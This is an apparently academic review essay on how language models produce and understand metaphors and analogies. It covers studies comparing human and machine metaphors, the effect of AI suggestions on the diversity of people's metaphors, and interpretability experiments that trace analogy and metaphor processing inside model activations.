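Littlemore, Perez-Sobrino and colleagues (2018), in *What makes a good metaphor?*, asked speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin to judge metaphors written by people and metaphors generated by MetaphorMagnet. Participants tended to like the metaphors that made sense to them and to think that a person had written them. In all three languages, people preferred conventional and moderately novel metaphors to extremely novel ones. For example, "A blue flame shot out of his eyes" is new but builds on the familiar idea of anger as heat, whereas "the wall is a purple pen" doesn't build on any familiar idea.

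There is little evidence of this kind about language models. *CMDAG* (2024) reports that only 32–55% of the Chinese sentences that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote were reasonable metaphors, depending on the model and the instructions, but those models are now old. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) compares a human poem with one that a language model wrote from the same prompt, but one poem by one poet can't support a general ranking of humans and models.

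*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) compares people and models most directly. It gave 24 people and 24 language models the same eight tasks, which involved inventing words and using metaphors. The models scored higher overall for originality, elaboration and flexibility, and did better on six of the tasks, though a program awarded these scores.

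Automatic judges can differ a lot from human ones. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had three language models rank metaphors that people had also rated. The models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.68–0.87, but with the human ratings at only 0.31–0.38. Unlike the human raters, two of the three models strongly favoured metaphors that people had written with ideas from AI. Dinu and colleagues used a different scoring program, so their result may still be right, but it needs checking with human raters.

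### Writing with and without AI

Dong and Yakura's preprint is mainly about whether AI makes people's metaphors more alike. In March 2026 they recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each writer described a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or programme, and a messy room, by completing "It feels like ___" and explaining the comparison.

One group worked alone. A second first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third invented their own metaphors, and GPT-4o suggested only the explanations. 351 evaluators then rated the results from 0 to 100 for novelty, surprise, aptness and quality of explanation, without knowing whether AI had helped.

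To measure diversity, the researchers turned each metaphor into a vector and calculated its cosine similarity to the average of the other metaphors on the same topic from the same group. Lower figures in the table mean that the metaphors are less similar to this average, and so more diverse.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With AI ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
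| With AI explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas raised the ratings of individual metaphors but made the metaphors less varied as a group. Native speakers' ratings rose by 4.8 points for novelty and surprise and by 3.1 for aptness and explanation. Non-native speakers gained 3.7 points for aptness and explanation, but had no reliable gain in novelty and surprise. AI ideas raised the novelty of the weakest metaphors more than that of the best ones. The higher ratings suggest that GPT-4o's ideas were at least as good as many that the writers would have had alone, although the writers could choose among five ideas and improve them.

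With AI explanations, the metaphors themselves stayed about as varied as before. But when the researchers included the explanations in the vectors, this group's answers also became more alike, so GPT-4o seems to have given different ideas a common style.

Non-native speakers produced a more diverse pool than native speakers when working alone, and Dong and Yakura also conclude that AI ideas removed this advantage. The gap shrank from about 0.02 to less than 0.01, but the change was not statistically reliable. The evidence that AI ideas made the pool as a whole less diverse is much stronger.

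The researchers then tried to replace the writers with models. They wrote a profile of each writer, covering details such as age, education, first language and politics, and asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B to answer as that person. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one with AI ideas. Claude did best in the main comparison, with 75.3% of the diversity of the human-only pool. This figure appears to be based on diversity measured as one minus the similarity to the centre, which is about 0.44 for Claude and 0.59 for the human-only pool.

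The models' answers were more diverse when they wrote in the writers' own languages and then translated into English. Claude's similarity fell to 0.528, which would raise its share of human diversity to about 80%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, also increased diversity, but similarity mostly levelled off at about 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature fell below that, and about one word in seven of its output was then gibberish.

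The evaluators rated only metaphors that people wrote, with or without AI help. The experiment therefore shows that the simulated metaphors were more alike, but not whether they were typically worse than human ones.

### Why so many models compare time to a river

Models can produce very similar metaphors even when nobody asks them to imitate people. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, or 80.5%. Some answers offered several metaphors. The other comparisons formed many small groups,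 including sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and glaciers, with no second large cluster. Answers about time were also among the least diverse across the 12 topics they tried.

One explanation is that models retrieve common pairings. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it on about 950 general instructions and answers plus 30 examples of metaphors. None of the examples was about time or mentioned a river, yet a river became the model's favourite comparison for time. When they added one example using a source the model already favoured, that source appeared in 48–92% of answers, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn it. The favourites evidently came from the first stage of training. But the frequency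 of a pairing in the training text did not by itself predict whether the model would favour it, so retrieval can't just mean repeating the most frequent phrase.

Another explanation is that models can produce other metaphors but seldom do. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among twenty other apt sources. In 50 attempts it would write about 40 river metaphors and use most of the other sources once or not at all. Its answers would look much like those of a model that could produce only one good metaphor and occasionally produced a random one.

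Training for agreeable answers could make the safest choice even more likely. Fortier and colleagues found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after models were trained to follow instructions, and that later training on preferences made them only slightly more so. But a base model also became more repetitive when the researchers just put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request. With this opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Without it, the model compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. The model may have learned from its first training text that helpful assistants give familiar answers, so the two explanations are compatible.

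Changing the prompt can bring out less common metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. Averaged over topics, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), Claude answered "Time is a river" by default and "Time is a dumbwaiter in the mansion of existence" when given added context.

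It is also unclear how much more varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and many might choose that comparison if asked for a single metaphor. Asking a model 50 times in separate conversations is like asking one person 50 times and erasing their memory after each answer.

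Repeated use of the same metaphors is therefore good evidence of which ones a model favours, but it reveals little about whether the model understands any of them. People who say that time is a river may know exactly what the flow and the banks stand for, even though they didn't invent the comparison. When a model says it, that is poor evidence of invention, because the model could easily have retrieved the whole comparison. The dumbwaiter is less likely to be a stock phrase, but a reader could be supplying most of its meaning.

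A model would find it harder to retrieve an existing metaphor if the researcher chose the source. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) use this approach for product design in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asking people and models to design things such as backpacks by analogy with a random, remote source. For metaphor, a researcher could tell a model to describe time as a dumbwaiter and explain the comparison, then replace "dumbwaiter" with "river" or "tonsil" in the explanation. If the explanation still made just as much sense, the model had probably not used anything it knew about dumbwaiters.

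## What happens inside a model that handles analogy or metaphor

A model's explanation of why time is a dumbwaiter may sound convincing even if the model used nothing it knew about dumbwaiters. One way to check whether it used that knowledge is to replace "dumbwaiter" with another word. Another is to examine the model's internal activations, because two systems with the same score can work quite differently.

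In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow one of two patterns. The third token repeats the first in the ABA pattern, as in "lamp soup lamp", and the second in the ABB pattern, as in "lamp soup soup". After one complete example, the network saw the first two tokens of another, such as "tile moon", and had to continue the same pattern by adding "tile" for ABA or "moon" for ABB.

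In some training sets, any token could play either role. In others, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could memorize each token's role. If the example ended in an A-token, the network could answer with the new A-token without comparing the third token with the first two. Both kinds of network were nearly always right on new sequences like those in their training sets. Li and Webb then changed the internal numbers that should represent the third token's role. Networks trained on freely mixed tokens switched to the other pattern's answer 98% of the time, while those trained on fixed roles almost never did.

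A behavioural test can sometimes reveal the same difference. Networks trained on fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the researchers swapped the roles. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed the same test even after training on fixed roles, so a network doesn't always take an available shortcut. But a researcher has to suspect a particular shortcut before designing a test like this.

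### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activations for the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

The simplest tool for studying activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether a sentence mentions an animal. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change that information in the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

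In a causal intervention, researchers change some of a model's activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, as it did when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activity for preeclampsia. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. They can also remove a component to see whether the model still works without it.

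### From words to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used these tools on Llama 3 70B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it ABA and ABB puzzles with two complete examples and an unfinished third, and it got 95% right. They concluded that the model solves the puzzles in three stages.

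1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" link the third word of each example to the earlier word it repeats, and record that word's position. The second "lamp" in "lamp soup lamp" becomes something like "an A".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the completed examples to predict that the next word will also be an A.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, here "tile", and make it the likely answer.

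To test the first stage, the researchers compared prompts containing "lamp soup lamp" and "soup lamp lamp". Both examples end in the same word, but its role differs. If copying the activations for the final "lamp" from the second prompt into the first makes the model favour "moon" over "tile", those activations must represent the role and not just the word. They measured the effect with

score = [*z*′(moon) − *z*′(tile)] − [*z*(moon) − *z*(tile)],

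where *z* is the model's raw score for a word before patching and *z*′ is its score afterwards. If the model favoured "tile" by 4 points before and "moon" by 1 point after, the effect is 1 − (−4) = 5.

Only a small share of the heads had large effects, and these fell into the three expected groups. When the researchers removed the most important heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. The patching and removal tests each used only 20 sets of tokens, but together they are much stronger evidence than a probe.

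The relation in these puzzles is very simple, however. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used the same kind of pattern to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Recognising that two words are the same is much simpler than recognising that a splash rebounds as a frog does. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular words.

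Li and Webb's networks developed the first stage but not the other two. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations until the right word was in the position from which the network's output is taken. Even a network with no attention heads switched its answer every time the researchers changed the role. The variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design. Networks with a vocabulary of 50 tokens never switched, those with 100 switched 5% of the time, and those with 500 or more switched nearly 100% of the time. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

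### One concept in several formats

Someone who understands "opposite" can apply the concept in an open question, a multiple-choice test or another language. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, examined whether Llama 3.1 uses the same internal vector for a concept across these formats.

They started with function vectors, which other researchers had found by activation patching. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer when a prompt gives examples of a task. Adding the vector for opposites to the prompt "fast:" can make a model answer "slow". But the vectors depended on the format of the question. Vectors from multiple-choice questions about opposites were more similar to vectors from multiple-choice questions about categories than to vectors from open questions about opposites.

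The researchers then looked for heads in another way, by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checking whether they were most alike when the prompts shared a concept. They added up the outputs of the three best heads to get what they call a concept vector. Vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where the maximum is 1. Sometimes the vector represented the right concept even though the model's answer was wrong.

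The method found no shared vector for "next" or "previous". No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, compared with 0.75 for the best head for verbal concepts. Yet the larger Llama was right 98% of the time about which item comes before or after another in familiar lists, such as the days of the week. It seems to have handled "next" differently for different kinds of list. On letter-string puzzles, its accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% after two letters had moved, and 0% after ten had. This fits the idea that a model without a general concept of "next" has trouble with a new order, but its accuracy was already poor with the ordinary alphabet. The method could also have missed a concept that the model represents in a more complicated way than as a single direction.

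In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a follow-up study, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven concepts in four models and found that the two kinds of vector come from largely different heads. The five best heads for each kind did not overlap in any model. To compare the vectors' effects, they mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, then asked about a new word. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for opposites.

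| Questions that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open, in French | "su", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The "su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and answers to the multiple-choice questions began with a bracket. The concept vector was more consistent here, but concept vectors usually had smaller effects. They did very little when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. In the 2025 study, adding a concept vector to such a prompt made the larger Llama give the opposite only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for a function vector.

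So these models mostly don't use their most abstract version of a concept to produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set of heads may detect the concept while another uses it to answer, or that the abstract version may be a backup that the model seldom uses. This also affects how to interpret the ABA study, in which Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the correlation was 0.82). They used only one format, so the heads' output might depend on that format.

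### Finding a relation and failing to apply it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied how models go wrong on items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ____". They kept an item only if the model could name both authors when asked directly. They also dropped items the model could solve without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair, which removed the shortcut Johnson and colleagues had measured. For each of three models, they sampled 500 items it had solved and 500 it hadn't.

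First, they blocked the end of the prompt from receiving information from one earlier position at a time. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers disrupted the model most. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, so the model had probably already combined what it needed from the first pair at "Jane Austen". On items the model had failed to solve, blocking the word "as" often changed the answer too.

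To find out what the activations at "Jane Austen" contained, the researchers inserted them into a new prompt that listed pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and checked whether the model continued with "author of". The model gave this answer much less often for unsolved items, although facts about the individual people and books were still present. The new prompt also named the book, so the model could have worked out the relation while processing that prompt. The difference between solved and unsolved items is therefore better evidence than the success rate for either group alone.

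The researchers then tried to correct the errors. They replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation and had led to a right answer before. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the activations from the second term of the analogy to the word "as".

| | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors corrected by copying | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
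| Errors corrected in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

When a new first pair was enough, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. When copying helped, it had probably extracted the relation but not passed it on to where it was needed. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly have trouble noticing a relation and can apply it fairly easily once they do. The figures for copying are probably a little high, because the researchers tried every combination of layers and reported the best, but they still suggest why a model might describe a relation correctly and then not use it, as GPT-3 did with the genie and the gumballs.

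### Matching the parts of two stories

Lee and colleagues also used stories from StoryAnalogy, each with one analogous story and one distractor that shared many of its nouns. A probe on Qwen's activations distinguished the analogous pairs from the distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, where guessing would give 50%. But the probe could have done this by detecting the nouns that the distractor pairs shared, so the result doesn't show that the activations represented an analogy.

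Their other measure, the Mutual Alignment Score, is closer to structure mapping. It compares the activations for every token in one story with those for every token in the other, and counts the pairs in which each token is the other's closest match. The score is this count divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. Suppose one story is "frogs hop lawn" and the other is "drops bounce pavement". If "hop" and "bounce" are each other's closest match, and so are "lawn" and "pavement", but "frogs" is closest to "bounce", the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

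The right story had the higher score when Qwen chose it, especially in the middle layers. When Qwen chose wrongly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", the kind of pairing Gentner's theory predicts. However, the score matches tokens one by one and doesn't measure whether the matched parts stand in the same relations. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the alignment would change the model's choice.

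Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built relations into their task. They trained a one-layer network on two sets of made-up items with the same pattern of relations, rather like learning about the solar system and the atom with all the names replaced by codes. The network also learned most of the counterparts (this item in one set corresponds to that item in the other) and had to work out the rest. It first memorised the facts, then learned to combine them, and only later found the missing counterparts. By then its vectors for the two sets had similar arrangements, and it could get from an item to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time:

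counterpart ≈ item + *f*.

This is like the arithmetic that solves some word analogies, except that here the network had to learn the arrangement from the relations. It probably didn't find the held-out counterparts by elimination, although it could have in principle, because by default each set had ten items and the researchers held out a tenth of the counterparts, leaving only one missing. The network failed when there were only 100 kinds of relation, and the number of relations wouldn't matter to a solver that relied on elimination.

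The researchers report similar signs in language models, with the alignment developing from layer to layer. But Liu and colleagues found little evidence of such parallelograms inside four larger models on real word analogies. The order of learning may also matter. In *Feature Resemblance* (2026), simplified models that learned facts in sequence carried an attribute over from one thing to a similar one only if they had learned about the similarity first.

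### A direction for metaphor

With metaphors, a model may have stored the figurative meaning. Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this for idioms such as "kick the bucket" in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. They gave a small Llama model unfinished sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" fits the literal one. Then they replaced the activations for the idiom with average values, one layer at a time. In the first four layers, this made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. In later layers it had almost no effect, so the model seems to retrieve an idiom's meaning in the first few layers. A new metaphor like "rain is hopping frogs" has no stored meaning to retrieve, so a model would have to combine what it knows about frogs and rain.

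In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) looked for a general difference between metaphorical and literal sentences in seven models. One task was to label sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphorical. Activation patching showed that the full stop after the sentence carried much of the relevant information.

The researchers then looked for a small part of the activations, called a subspace, that was enough to change the label. They trained a matrix **R** to pick out 16 or 32 dimensions from the full list of numbers **h**, and replaced only that part:

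**h**(new) = **h** − **RR**ᵀ**h** + **RR**ᵀ**μ**.

Here **RR**ᵀ**h** is the part of **h** that lies in the subspace, and **μ** is the average list for sentences of the opposite kind. Suppose **h** is (5, 2, 7) for a literal sentence, the subspace covers only the second number, and the average for metaphorical sentences has 6 in that place. The new list is then (5, 6, 7), because only the part in the subspace changes.

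This changed the label in the intended direction for 81% of sentences in Gemma 2 9B and 79% in Llama 3.1 8B. The other models ranged from 64% to 84%. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard probe on Llama's activations and tried to change the labels with its direction. The probe's direction had almost no effect (0.04–0.05 on their measure for adjectives), while the difference between the average metaphorical and average literal activations had a much larger one (0.23–0.47). A direction that is useful for classifying sentences may therefore not be one the model uses.

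The researchers trained the subspace to change a label, so it might represent little more than which label to give. To check this, they asked models to explain an adjective's meaning and changed the activations while the models wrote. Llama originally explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery", but with the change it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". The subspace therefore affects more than the label, but not very reliably. Depending on the model and method, 12–52% of literal explanations became metaphorical and 3–28% of metaphorical ones became literal. Another model judged the explanations and agreed with a human on 79% of 100 sampled, so the smallest of these effects may be judging errors.

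One subspace worked across eight kinds of adjective, including those for temperature, taste and texture. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed more labels in every group than a subspace trained on that group alone. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of a general concept of metaphor. But the same change applies to "a warm welcome" and "a bitter defeat", so the subspace can't contain the meaning of any particular metaphor, such as what warmth suggests about a welcome. It helps the model detect that a word is metaphorical, but interpreting the metaphor involves a systematic mapping between source and target, as Ye and colleagues note in their review of linguistic theories.

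Li and colleagues also changed models' judgments of whether a sentence such as "The politician is transparent" was an apt paraphrase of "The politician is glass". Judging a paraphrase is closer to interpretation, but changing "apt" to "inapt" still doesn't show how the model connected glass with politicians. Most of the adjectives also have figurative senses that a dictionary would list, so the change from "slippery" to "unfriendly" could be a switch from one stored meaning of "icy" to another.

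### What transfer from frogs to rain would look like

To find evidence of conceptual transfer, researchers would need to identify the relation itself and change it. Rain is a poor target for this test because a model has already learned that rain splashes. An invented word would be better, as in "The glims are hopping frogs."

Researchers could start with literal sentences about how frogs and snails move, and look for a subspace that represents the difference between hopping and crawling. They would then give the model the sentence about glims and replace only the part of the activations in that subspace with its value for snails. If the model had been using the frogs' movement to infer what glims do, it should now predict that a glim creeps along instead of springing up after touching the ground. Its answers about whether glims are green or have legs should stay the same. If those changed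 too, the researchers would probably have replaced the model's whole representation of a frog, not just the part about movement.

The subspace comes from literal sentences about animals, so if it also controlled the model's inferences about glims, the model would be using the same representation of movement for the source and the target. The subspace should also control these inferences when the source is a grasshopper or when the question is multiple choice. With "snow is hopping frogs", the relation might be active at the word "frogs" but not affect the model's predictions about snow, because the model also encodes the fact that snow settles. That would be an internal counterpart of Gentner's evaluation stage.

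None of the studies above does this for a metaphor. A failed experiment would also be hard to interpret, since the model might represent the relation elsewhere or have a backup mechanism. Most of the language models whose activations these researchers examined date from 2024 or earlier, so stronger current models may work differently.

### Whether the process has to be human

Someone could object that it doesn't matter how a model gets from frogs to rain, as long as it does. Millière and Rathkopf hold that any general method of addition counts, and this view seems to apply equally well to metaphor. Psychologists also disagree about whether people understand new metaphors by comparison or by categorisation, so models have no agreed human process to match.

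As the objection says, the process needn't resemble a human one. Llama 3 70B found the right word with three groups of attention heads, while Li and Webb's networks did it by rotation, and accepting only the method that seems more familiar would be arbitrary. The form in which a model stores its concepts doesn't determine whether it understands them either. Understanding depends on how the model uses the content it represents, and *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that vectors may be able to represent a concept or procedure even if a particular model can't use it.

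But a process counts as transfer only if what the model infers about the target depends on a relation in the source, including in cases unlike those it trained on. Right answers alone don't show this. The networks that had learned fixed roles also got nearly everything right, though their answers hardly depended on whether the third token in the example repeated the first or the second. The experiment with glims tests for this dependence, and any mechanism that passed would count.

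A model that uses an unfamiliar process may also fail where people would not expect, which is a practical reason to study the process. People who know which day comes after Tuesday can usually also find the next item in a shuffled list. Llama 3.1 could name the next day but mostly failed on shuffled lists. One possible explanation is that it has separate representations of "next", which could not have been inferred from its score on the days of the week.
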